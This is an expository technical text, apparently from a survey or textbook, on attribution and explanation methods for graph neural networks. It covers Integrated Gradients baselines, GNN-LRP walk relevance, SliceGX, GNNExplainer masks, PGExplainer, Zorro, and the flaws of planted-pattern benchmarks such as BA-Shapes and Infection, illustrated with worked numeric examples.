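### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

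Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the flat-score problem by collecting slopes along a path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the slope on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

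The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

In the earlier example, neighbour a sends a message of 3, neighbour b sends a message of 1, and the score is 3 − ReLU(3 − m), where m is the sum of the messages. With a baseline of zero, m grows from 0 to 4. The slope is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 for the rest, so a contributes 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 and b contributes 0.75, which happen to equal the proportional shares. If the baseline is instead a message of 2 from each neighbour, a's message rises to 3 while b's falls to 1. Then m stays at 4, where the slope is 0, so both contributions are zero. Both answers are valid because the first compares the input with no messages and the second compares it with two equal messages.

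Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, such as a black image. In a citation network, the natural counterpart is a graph whose papers contain no words. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that features equal to zero get no contribution when the baseline is zero. The same is true in a B-cos network. The absence of a word could therefore never count as evidence for a topic.

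Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, tested several baselines on three-layer GCNs trained on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. They set the features of the highest-scoring nodes to zero and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. With a zero or uniformly random baseline, the probability rose on all three datasets, so the selected nodes had on balance been lowering it. Adding Gaussian noise to the input gave a better baseline on Cora. On artificial graphs with planted "house" patterns and high homophily, the average fall was −0.06 (a rise) for the zero baseline, 0.02 for the uniform one and 0.01 for the noisy one.

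The poor result for the zero baseline is surprising, because the test makes the same comparison by setting features to zero. The selection of nodes may have contributed. Simpson and colleagues rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1, kept the nodes scoring above 0.8, and left the choice of threshold to future work. Their own variant replaces the straight line with shortest paths through the graph, from a distant node to the target. It had the highest fidelity on CiteSeer and PubMed, but its contributions add up to a total over all the paths instead of a single difference in score.

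### Relevance of whole walks

Gradient methods usually give each node one score, which merges all the routes by which its features reach the target. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, keep the routes apart. Their method, GNN-LRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards and at each neuron splits it among the inputs in proportion to what they sent. GNN-LRP also records which node the score passes through in every layer. For a GCN the rule is

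$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'} \sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\ldots}$$

Capital letters stand for nodes in successive layers and small letters for neurons within them. λ is the weight on the message, $h_j$ is the output of neuron j, and $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance that has reached neuron k along the later part of the walk. The fraction is the share of neuron k's input that came from neuron j of node J. A walk's contribution is the sum of the relevance of all features at its first node. To explain a target node's class, the procedure starts with that node's score, so every walk ends there.

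The modified weight is $w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma\max(0, w)$, where the user chooses γ. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives 3 from one input and −2 from another. With γ = 0, the inputs get relevance shares of 3 and −2, which are large and nearly cancel. With γ = 1, the positive contribution doubles to 6, so the shares become 6/4 = 1.5 and −2/4 = −0.5. They still add up to 1 but are less extreme, which makes explanations of deep networks less noisy.

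The four-paper graph illustrates the whole procedure. Each paper has a single feature, with the earlier values of −1.8 for v, 3.6 for a, 1.8 for b and −0.9 for c, and all learned weights are 1. The first layer's averages are 1.2 at v, 0.9 at a and −0.3 at b, but a ReLU now replaces the −0.3 with zero. The second layer gives v a score of (1.2 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.7.

Working backwards, we assign 0.4 of this score to v's first-layer value and 0.3 to a's. The value at v came from messages of −0.6 from v itself, 1.2 from a and 0.6 from b, so its 0.4 splits into −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The value at a came from messages of 1.8 from a itself and −0.9 from v, so its 0.3 splits into 0.6 and −0.3.

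| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| v → v → v | −0.2 |
| a → v → v | 0.4 |
| b → v → v | 0.2 |
| v → a → v | −0.3 |
| a → a → v | 0.6 |
| any walk with b in the middle | 0 |

The walks add up to 0.7. Grouping them by first node gives contributions of −0.5 for v, 1.0 for a, 0.2 for b and 0 for c. Paper c contributes nothing because its only route to the target passes through b, where the ReLU is off.

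We can score an edge in a particular layer by adding up the relevance of the walks that use it in that layer. The message from a to v scores 0.4 in the first layer and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 in the second. Adding up every walk that uses the link a–v at any point gives 0.7. These link scores do not generally add up to the prediction, because a walk over two links counts towards both.

Hop scores also depend on how the walks are grouped. Grouping them by the distance of their first node from the target gives the target −0.5 and its one-hop neighbours 1.2. Grouping them by the farthest node they visit gives −0.2 and 0.9, because the walk v → a → v then counts as one hop instead of zero. Both groupings add up to 0.7, so the total doesn't show which one was used, and a hop chart needs to state it.

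We can also score a group of nodes by summing the scores of the walks that stay inside the group. For v and a this sum is 0.5, which matches the network's output when we silence b and leave all the averaging weights unchanged. If we delete b from the graph, v averages over two papers instead of three, and the output is 0.9. Like the exact contributions in the linear example, walk scores do not predict the effect of deleting a node.

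Schnake and colleagues justify scoring walks by noting that the edge weights enter once in every layer and are multiplied together. In a ReLU network without bias terms (learned constants added to a neuron's input), the output is exactly a sum of terms, each containing one edge weight per layer. LRP with γ = 0 computes these terms. With bias terms, some of the score may go unassigned, although they report that LRP loses less than gradients do when the biases are negative.

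Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP in general because two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still get different LRP contributions. This happens because the splitting rule depends on how each network is built. It is a serious fault if a contribution is supposed to describe only how the output depends on the input. It matters less if the aim is to trace the route information took inside one trained network, since two networks with the same outputs may use different routes. The dependence on γ is harder to defend, because the user chooses γ and it is not part of the network.

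Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order given by each explanation and averaging the network's output as the nodes were added. On a GCN that classifies artificial graphs, GNN-LRP scored 2.72, GNNExplainer 2.65, LRP with node scores 2.29 and a random order 0.75. They call GNN-LRP systematically the best method in their benchmark, although GNNExplainer scored slightly higher in this test on sentence sentiment (20.23 against 20.05). GNN-LRP did better on the same sentences when the task was to remove nodes while changing the output as little as possible. All the networks in the benchmark make predictions about whole graphs, sentences, molecules or images, so none of them classifies nodes.

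### Finding the strongest walks without listing them all

If every node has ten neighbours and a self-loop, each layer multiplies the number of walks by 11. Three layers give 11³ = 1,331 walks into a single target, and four give 14,641. The basic version of GNN-LRP needs a separate forward and backward pass for each walk.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, find the walks with the largest relevance without computing the rest. This works because the relevance of a walk through single neurons is a product with one factor per layer. The best continuation from a given neuron to the target therefore doesn't depend on how the walk reached that neuron, so the search has to store only that continuation.

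In the four-paper example, a walk that starts at a can continue through v, which gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, or through a again, which gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The search stores only the 0.6 for a. It stores 0.2 for b and −0.3 for v in the same way, then picks the largest stored value. A simpler search that followed the biggest share back from the target would go to v first, because 0.4 is more than 0.3, and would miss the strongest walk. In a deeper network, the search starts each lower layer from the stored values, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers.

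To find the second-best walk, the search groups the remaining walks by the layer where they first depart from the best one. It finds the best walk in each group, mostly using stored values, and repeats this until it has K walks. Because the product of two negative factors is positive, the search ranks walks by absolute value and continues until K of them are positive.

This is exact for walks through single neurons, but a walk through nodes sums over many of those. For example, ten neuron-level walks with a relevance of 0.1 each give a node-level walk a relevance of 1.0, which is more than that of a node-level walk made up of a single neuron-level walk of 0.5. To search at the level of nodes, Xiong and colleagues assume that the neurons within a node split their relevance in similar ways, and choose each step by its total over the neurons. They have no proof that this finds the right walks.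 On ten graphs from each of four datasets, the results mostly agreed with a full enumeration when γ was at least 0.2 in every layer, but agreed poorly when γ was 0. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2022) uses the same product structure to add up all the walks inside a subgraph.

In their largest test, a node classification task, Xiong and colleagues simulated an infection among 1,000 people, 2% of whom were infected at the start. At each of four time steps, every carrier infected each neighbour with probability 0.6. A four-layer GCN predicted who would be infected at the end with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for a predictor that knew the simulation's rules and settings. The true chain of infection was among the five strongest walks 94% of the time. Two methods that assembled chains from Integrated Gradients edge scores found it less often.

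Finding the strongest walk took 0.14 seconds, and the top 25 took 1.2 seconds. Xiong and colleagues estimate that listing every walk would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years. GNNExplainer took about a minute to score the edges.

The match with the true chains strictly measures plausibility, but here it is also decent evidence of faithfulness, because a network could hardly get so close to the best possible accuracy without using the routes of infection. A list of top walks still leaves out the evidence against the predicted class. In the four-paper example, the positive walks add up to 1.2, but the score is 0.7.

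### Explaining the prediction at a chosen layer

GNN-LRP records what happens in every layer, but always relative to the final score. *SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead identifies which class the network would predict if it stopped early, and which nodes would account for that prediction. It cuts the network after layer l and applies the original final classifier to the embeddings from that layer. If the prediction is right after layer 1 but wrong after layer 2, a developer can look for the cause among the nodes that enter at layer 2.

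An explanation at layer l is a connected subgraph that passes one of two tests. Either the full network and the cut network both still predict the original class from the subgraph alone, or both change their prediction when its edges disappear. Many subgraphs may pass, so SliceGX ranks sets of nodes S by

$$f(S) = \beta\, I(S) + (1-\beta)\, D(S).$$

I(S) is the fraction of all nodes that at least one member of S influences by more than a threshold. D(S) is the fraction that lie within l hops of a member of S and have an embedding sufficiently different from that member's. In a seven-node example from Yu and colleagues, the best set of three nodes influences all seven, and six meet the condition for D(S). With β = 0.7, its score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6/7 = 0.96.

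The search considers only nodes within l hops of the target. It adds nodes in pairs, each time choosing the pair that raises f the most, and then adds any nodes needed to connect them. If the resulting subgraph fails both tests, the search swaps out the lowest-scoring nodes one by one, and if that does not work, it returns the whole l-hop neighbourhood. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but Yu and colleagues prove that a greedy search reaches at least half of the best possible value of f.

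That guarantee applies to f, not the prediction. Neither I nor D involves the target's class, and I includes influence on all nearby nodes, not just the target. Yu and colleagues also base I on the expected gradient, which depends only on the graph's shape under the assumptions of Xu and colleagues. The link to the prediction comes almost entirely from the final test.

Yu and colleagues compared explainers on three-layer GCNs, using 100 target nodes per dataset and the full network (l = 3). The competing methods included *FlowX* (2022), which scores walks (called "message flows" in that paper) and treats GNN-LRP as a special case. SubgraphX searches for subgraphs with high Shapley values. Each cell gives Fid+ (higher is better), then Fid− (lower is better).

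| Explainer | Cora | Coauthor CS | YelpChi |
|---|---|---|---|
| SliceGX | 0.71 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.13 |
| FlowX | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.24 |
| SubgraphX | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.51 / 0.15 | over 24 hours |
| GNNExplainer | 0.11 / 0.82 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.42 |

SliceGX also had the best scores on the other three datasets and was 6 to 55 times faster than its competitors. On the Amazon graph, however, its Fid+ was only 0.17 and its Fid− was 0.45.

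The size of the explanations makes these results less impressive. Yu and colleagues let each explanation include up to 5% of all nodes in the graph, or about 135 papers on Cora. For many targets that could be most or all of the receptive field, which would make a low Fid− uninformative. SliceGX also checks whether a subgraph preserves or changes the class before returning it, so it selects for something very close to what the fidelity scores measure.

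In a case study that shows the intended use, a GCN labelled node 6515, a fraudulent review, as benign. The networks cut after layers 1 and 2 gave the correct label, and the error appeared at layer 3. Yu and colleagues compared the explanations for layers 2 and 3 and attributed the error to node 306, a benign review three hops away. They suggested retraining the third layer or using a two-layer network.

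The diagnosis is plausible, but rerunning the network without node 306 would test it more directly. The final classifier was trained on layer 3 embeddings, so its output on layer 2 embeddings may be unreliable. If the label changes between layers 2 and 3, the cause could be this mismatch or new information from three hops away.

### Contributions by distance in a breast-cancer study

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) compares saliency (the plain gradient), Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and LRP on the same networks. The task is graph classification. Each tissue sample is a graph of interacting proteins with gene activity as the node features, and the network predicts whether the sample is tumour or normal tissue. Because there is no target node, the study measures distances from four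 known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC.

Before studying patients, Higgins and colleagues planted signals in small artificial graphs. The class of a graph depended on a single node, a hub and its neighbours, a connected "pathway" of five nodes, or a "cascade" of five nodes with increasing strength. The networks classified all test graphs correctly. The table shows the fraction of the total absolute contribution that each method assigned to the planted nodes, averaged over 20 graphs.

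| Planted signal | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Hub and neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The pathway and cascade graphs have 12 nodes, so a method that scored every node equally would reach 5/12, or 0.42. Saliency and GNNExplainer are barely above that. Saliency was still the best at identifying the single decisive node, which it ranked first in every graph, while Integrated Gradients and LRP did so in 70%. When the signal is spread over several nodes, methods that use the feature values as well as the slopes have a clear advantage.

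These scores still measure plausibility. All five pathway nodes rise or fall together, so a network could classify perfectly from two of them, and a faithful explanation would then omit the other three. The results also depend on the trained network. In a separate comparison of LRP rules, where the single-node network was only 80% accurate, the same rule put just 0.16 of its total on the decisive node.

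On the patient data, Higgins and colleagues averaged the absolute contributions of all genes at each distance from a cancer gene. These are the averages around BRCA1:

| Hops from BRCA1 | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.066 |

The two methods have different scales, so only the shapes of their results across hops are comparable, and these are opposite. Higgins and colleagues call the pattern for Integrated Gradients and LRP the "eye of the storm", in which contributions are small at the cancer gene, peak among its direct neighbours and decline further out. For BRCA1, however, LRP gives 0.001 at one hop and 0.003 at two, so its peak is not among the direct neighbours.

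The low scores at the centre of the network may come from the data. Integrated Gradients gives exactly zero to all four cancer genes, whereas saliency gives high scores to TP53 and ESR1. Input values of zero for these genes would produce this pattern, because Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and LRP both multiply by the input and saliency does not. Checking the four input values would confirm or rule out this explanation.

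The peak at one hop also seems to come from a few genes with very high scores. For Integrated Gradients, the average contribution within one hop of a cancer gene is 4 to 11 times the average elsewhere. Yet a randomly chosen gene from inside this neighbourhood outranks one from outside only 26% to 29% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so most of the neighbours have low scores.

Well-connected genes may be among those few. Higgins and colleagues score each gene by how far the contributions at one and two hops exceed those farther away. For Integrated Gradients, this score has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the gene's number of links. After a correction for the number of links, TP53, BRCA1 and ESR1 stayed in the top 1% of a ranking that combined several explainers, so connectivity does not fully explain the rankings. But a hop profile that peaks near a hub is weak evidence about the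 disease until it is shown to differ from the profiles of equally connected genes with no known role in cancer.

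## GNNExplainer: edge masks tested on planted patterns

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) weakens parts of the input and checks whether the prediction changes, whereas gradients and relevance propagation trace the prediction backwards through the network. The method attaches an adjustable value between 0 and 1 to every edge near the target node, then searches for values that keep the predicted class with as few edges as possible. On artificial graphs containing house-shaped patterns, it picked out the houses better than two competing methods. Later papers adopted the same test, but a network can classify the nodes of a house correctly without relying on the whole house.

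### Fitting the mask

GNNExplainer first cuts out the target's receptive field, which had fewer than 100 nodes in the original experiments. The ideal explanation is the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction:

$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S).$$

Y is the predicted class, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. For class probabilities $p_c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. H(Y) is the same for every subgraph, so maximising the mutual information means finding a subgraph of limited size that makes the prediction as certain as possible.

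A receptive field with 30 edges already has more than a billion subgraphs, too many to try one by one. GNNExplainer therefore allows an edge to be partly present and adjusts all the edges together by gradient descent. The loss it minimises is

$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat y \mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\ X=X_c\big).$$

Φ is the trained network, which stays unchanged, and ŷ is the class it predicts from the whole receptive field. $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for every edge of the receptive field, and $X_c$ contains the features. M contains one learnable number per edge. The sigmoid function σ maps that number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the result by the edge's entry in $A_c$.

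Minimising this loss can select a different subgraph from maximising the mutual information. Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on the whole receptive field, and 0.05 and 0.95 on some subgraph. The subgraph lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.20, which raises the mutual information even though the predicted class has changed. But the loss rises from 0.51 to 3.0, so gradient descent would avoid this subgraph. Ying and colleagues recommend the loss for users who want to know why the network predicted a particular class. Their step from whole subgraphs to fractional edges also relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. They defend the step by observing that the results are often good.

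The loss alone gives little reason to discard harmless edges, so most implementations add two penalties. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the full objective as

$$\min_\Omega\ \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat y,\ \Phi(v;G_S(\Omega))\big) + \alpha\,\lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta\,H(\Omega).$$

Ω is the set of mask values σ(M), and CE is the loss above. The α term adds up the mask values, which penalises large explanations. The β term is the average entropy of the individual values. Entropy is highest when a value is 0.5, so this term pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The user chooses α and β, and Ying and colleagues set α to 0.005.

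A second mask, F, selects features. GNNExplainer replaces a masked feature with a value Z drawn from those that occur in the data, using $X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F$. The original feature remains where F = 1, and the random draw replaces it where F = 0. If the absence of "theorem" helped the network rule out a theory paper, draws that contain the word would change the prediction. Multiplying the features by F would miss words whose absence matters, because their features are already zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline misses them for the same reason.

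In the last step, GNNExplainer turns the mask into a subgraph by deleting edges with values below a cut-off and keeping the connected piece that contains the target. It uses the highest cut-off that leaves an explanation of at least a preset size. For the artificial graphs, Ying and colleagues set this size to the size of the planted pattern.

### What a mask value measures

A mask value says how much of an edge the optimisation kept, which can be very different from how much the edge added to the score. Consider a network with one linear layer and two classes, in which the target's score is the sum of messages from four neighbours and the sigmoid of the score is the probability of the predicted class. Neighbour a sends 2, b sends 0.5, c sends −1 and d sends 0, so the score is 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Without the β term, the best mask has these values:

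| Neighbour | Contribution to the score | Mask, α = 0.005 | Mask, α = 0.05 | Mask, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| c | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the smallest penalty, a and b both get a mask value of 1, although a contributes four times as much. As the penalty grows, the value for b drops to 0, while its contribution stays at 0.5. The mask also makes the network more certain than it was on the full graph. With only a and b left, the score is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. This happens because the loss rewards any increase in the probability of the predicted class, even one that comes from hiding evidence against that class.

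He and colleagues prove the general version. In a network with one linear layer, the mutual information is highest when the subgraph consists of exactly the edges with a positive contribution. In deeper networks, an edge's best mask value is 1 if strengthening the edge raises the class score at every mask value from 0 to 1, and 0 if it always lowers the score. Nonlinear networks seldom guarantee that the score will move in only one direction, but they report that it does so surprisingly often in practice. When it does, GNNExplainer does little more than read the sign of each edge's gradient.

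This is why GNNExplainer cannot distinguish evidence against a class from irrelevant evidence, a known weakness of the method. Both c and d get a 0 in the table. He and colleagues point out that the user can recover the difference by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target. In the example, c would then get a 1 and d would stay at 0.

Running the method twice for the same class can also give different explanations. In the earlier example, the score is 3 − ReLU(3 − m), where m is the sum of the messages from two neighbours. If both neighbours send 3, either message alone gives the full score of 3. The size penalty discourages keeping both messages, and the β term discourages keeping half of each, so the mask ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1) depending on where it started. Both explanations are correct, but a user who sees only one will think the other neighbour is irrelevant.

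A run can also get stuck at a worse answer. Suppose paper c reaches the target v only through paper b, and the score is $\omega_{bv}(4\,\omega_{cb} - 1)$, where each ω is the mask value on a link. Keeping both links gives a score of 3. But if both values start close to zero, raising $\omega_{bv}$ lowers the score, because the −1 from b outweighs the $4\,\omega_{cb}$ from c. Raising $\omega_{cb}$ has almost no effect while $\omega_{bv}$ is near zero. With a small size penalty, gradient descent can therefore stop at either (1, 1) or (0, 0), where the explanation is empty.

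The number of steps also matters. Ying and colleagues report 100 to 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Their optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 300 steps could shift M by about 0.3, and a mask value that started at 0.5 would end between 0.43 and 0.57. Unless the real learning rate was higher, such a mask partly reflects its starting point.

### PGExplainer and Zorro

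GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every target, whereas PGExplainer (2020) learns a single mask generator for many targets. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) summarise the method in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*. For each edge, PGExplainer concatenates the embeddings of the nodes and feeds the result to a small network, which outputs the probability of selecting that edge. During training, it samples nearly binary masks from these probabilities and adjusts the small network so that the masked graphs keep the original predictions. Once trained, it can explain a new target without further optimisation.

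Sharing a generator should make explanations more consistent, since edges with similar embeddings get similar probabilities. For the same reason, it may explain an unusual target badly. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) points out that PGExplainer also needs access to the network's embeddings and does not explain predictions in terms of features.

Zorro, the method Funke and colleagues propose, selects nodes and features instead of edges, and each is either in the explanation or out of it. They object that earlier methods test an explanation with only one set of values for the discarded input, usually all zeros. In their example, the network puts a target in class 1 if the features of four nodes add up to at least 0. With all features set to zero, the sum is 0 and the class is still 1, so even an empty explanation passes. That explanation fails if one of the features is changed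 to −1.

Zorro therefore fills the discarded features with random values and measures how often the network still predicts the original class. Funke and colleagues call the expected share RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, which studies how much of a signal one can discard and still reconstruct it. They also define a stability score,

$$\gamma(S) = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal Y)},$$

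where $\mathcal Y$ is 1 if the prediction survives a random filling and 0 if it does not. If it survives with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q). An explanation with q = 0.9 has a stability of 0.92, but so does one with q = 0.1, which nearly always fails. Stability alone is therefore not enough, and Zorro maximises the share q itself. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the method adds nodes and features greedily, one at a time.

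Funke and colleagues applied Zorro to real datasets and found that some predictions had several explanations with no overlap. Each was enough for the network to predict the class, as either of the two messages was in the restarts example. They also found that different kinds of graph neural network based their decisions on very different amounts of the input. Zorro beat its competitors on RDT-Fidelity, as expected since it optimises for that measure, and also on several existing tests. Choosing the noise raises a similar problem to choosing the baseline in Integrated Gradients, because random word lists may look unlike any real paper.

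### Finding the house

The inventors of early methods for explaining image classifiers compared the resulting maps by eye, without any quantitative test. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, contrasts this with graph explainers, which had numerical tests from the start. The best known of these tests is BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues introduced with GNNExplainer.

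BA-Shapes begins with a random graph of 300 nodes, made by the Barabási–Albert procedure, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Ying and colleagues attached 80 "houses" to randomly chosen nodes of this graph. Each house has five nodes and six edges, arranged as a square with a triangular roof. They then added 70 random edges, a tenth of the total number of nodes (700). The nodes have no features, and the network must sort them into four classes: top of a house, middle, bottom, and not in a house. For a target inside a house, the six edges of that house are the correct explanation by definition.

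Three further datasets have the same design. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds features, Tree-Cycles attaches six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids instead. Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with the gradient of the network's loss with respect to each edge, and with average attention weights. The attention weights had to come from a separately trained GAT, so those results describe a different network.

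| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.882 | 0.815 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.739 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.612 |

These scores from 2019 are mainly of historical interest. The gain of up to 43.0% in the paper's summary is the relative gain over attention on Tree-Grid. The gain over the plain gradient on BA-Shapes is 5%. If GNNExplainer mostly follows the sign of the gradient, as He and colleagues argue, we would expect a small gap.

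Ying and colleagues call the score "explanation accuracy". According to Himmelhuber and colleagues, it is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random edge of the house gets a higher mask value than a random edge outside it. This score can be high even when the explanation is useless, because most edges in a receptive field lie outside the house. Suppose six edges are in the house and 194 are outside, and the mask ranks six outside edges first and the six house edges next. The score is 188/194, or 0.97, but an explanation made of the top six edges contains no house edges.

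Himmelhuber and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on a three-layer GCN and computed two stricter scores. One is the area under the precision-recall curve, which drops when wrong edges rank near the top. The other is recall, the share of the pattern's edges among the six or twenty edges kept.

| Target | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Recall, 6 edges kept | Recall, 20 edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
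| Top of house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shoulder (middle) | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Six-node ring | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

For shoulder nodes, the ROC area is almost perfect, but the six edges that a user would see include only half of the house. The ROC area of 0.71 for rings is far below the 0.948 that Ying and colleagues reported, so the results depend strongly on the trained network and its settings. Keeping twenty edges recovers most of the pattern, but at least fourteen of them are wrong. A user with real data does not know that six is the right number, and Himmelhuber and colleagues object that setting the size in advance leaks part of the answer into the test.

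### Why the network may not use the house

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, challenge the use of planted patterns as the ground truth for explanations. They list five pitfalls, concerning bias terms, redundant evidence, trivial explanations, weak networks and mismatched architectures.

A bias term can make one class the default. In BA-2Motif, every graph contains either a house or a five-node ring, so a network could classify every graph correctly by detecting only houses and labelling all other graphs as rings. An explainer that marked the ring's edges would then score well, even though those edges played no part in the prediction.

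A planted pattern is redundant when a network needs only part of it to classify a node. If a network can recognise a shoulder node from the roof triangle alone, a faithful explainer would return the triangle's three edges and miss half of the ground-truth edges. An explainer that returned the whole house would get a perfect score.

An explanation is trivial if a method can find it without examining the network. Each house has six internal edges, and on average about two edges connect it to the rest of the graph, the one that attached it and one of those added at random. Any two of its nodes are at most two hops apart. A method that marked the edges closest to the target would therefore find much of the house, even for an untrained network. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) similarly argues that random nodes or edges can recover the ground-truth explanation in some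 existing benchmarks.

Networks with low accuracy cause a more obvious problem. They have not learned the pattern well enough to use it, so an explainer loses points for correctly reporting what the network used instead. Ying and colleagues guarded against this by training their node classifiers to at least 95% accuracy.

High accuracy does not show that a network detects the planted pattern, because its architecture may be unable to represent the pattern as the designers intended. In Tree-Cycles, every node has the same features, so a message-passing network can only distinguish nodes by how many neighbours they have, how many neighbours those have, and so on. A three-layer network cannot tell a node on an isolated six-node ring from a node in the middle of a long chain, because both have two neighbours at every step. It can still classify ring nodes correctly, since a binary tree contains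 no long chains, but it does so without detecting that the ring closes. The answer key nevertheless includes every edge of the ring.

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested whether the house is the best explanation by GNNExplainer's own objective. They gave their GCN only the house, only the target node, or the whole receptive field, and measured the entropy of its predictions. If the house were the best explanation, entropy should be lowest when the GCN was given only the house.

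| Input | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house does not consistently have lower entropy than these simple alternatives. The whole receptive field has slightly lower entropy for shoulder nodes, and the house improves on the bare target by only 0.04 for top nodes. But the house is clearly best for bottom nodes, and it improves on the bare target in all three columns. The table therefore weakens the case for using the house as an answer key for some targets but not all.

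The entropy values are also high in absolute terms. An entropy of 1 means at least as much uncertainty as a coin toss between two classes, and several values are above 1 even with the complete receptive field. Predictions this uncertain could be an example of the weak-network pitfall, in which case the table's results would be hard to generalise to better-trained networks.

For left shoulder nodes, the house led to the correct class in nearly all cases, but so did two smaller pieces of it, the bottom square and the roof triangle, with similarly low entropy. This is the redundancy that Faber and colleagues warn about. Himmelhuber and colleagues consider the smaller pieces better explanations by Occam's razor.

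They also checked whether the final subgraphs still led to the original prediction. Across BA-Shapes, the predicted class changed for 19% of GNNExplainer's subgraphs and 18% of PGExplainer's. For nodes at the tops of houses, with six edges kept, it changed for 66% of GNNExplainer's. These subgraphs fail to preserve the prediction, which is what GNNExplainer optimises for, because the cut-off removed edges that the prediction depended on. The mask had preserved the prediction before the cut-off. The figure was 39% for CF-GNNExplainer, but that method looks for edges whose removal changes the class, and those edges need not be enough on their own to preserve it.

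### The Infection benchmark

Faber and colleagues proposed three benchmarks in which the network has fewer ways to predict correctly without using the planted explanation. In the Infection benchmark, a few nodes of a random graph are infected, and each node's features record only whether it is infected or healthy. The class of a healthy node is the length of the shortest path to it from the nearest infected node. All nodes whose distance exceeds the network's number of layers share one class. The correct explanation for a target node is the path from the nearest infected node.

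Shin and colleagues used a version with 5,000 nodes. For a two-layer network, it has four classes: infected, one hop away, two hops away and farther. Many nodes have several shortest paths, any of which would explain the class. Shin and colleagues therefore followed the advice of Faber and colleagues and scored only targets with a single shortest path, which left 1,057 nodes for the two-layer network and 974 for the three-layer one.

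This design addresses several of the pitfalls. Suppose an infected node s reaches target t only through p. Neither link is redundant, because cutting either one changes the correct class. Marking the edges nearest to t does not solve the task either, since t may have many neighbours and only one of them leads to s. A network can reach high accuracy only if it uses the signal from s, which has no other route of the right length.

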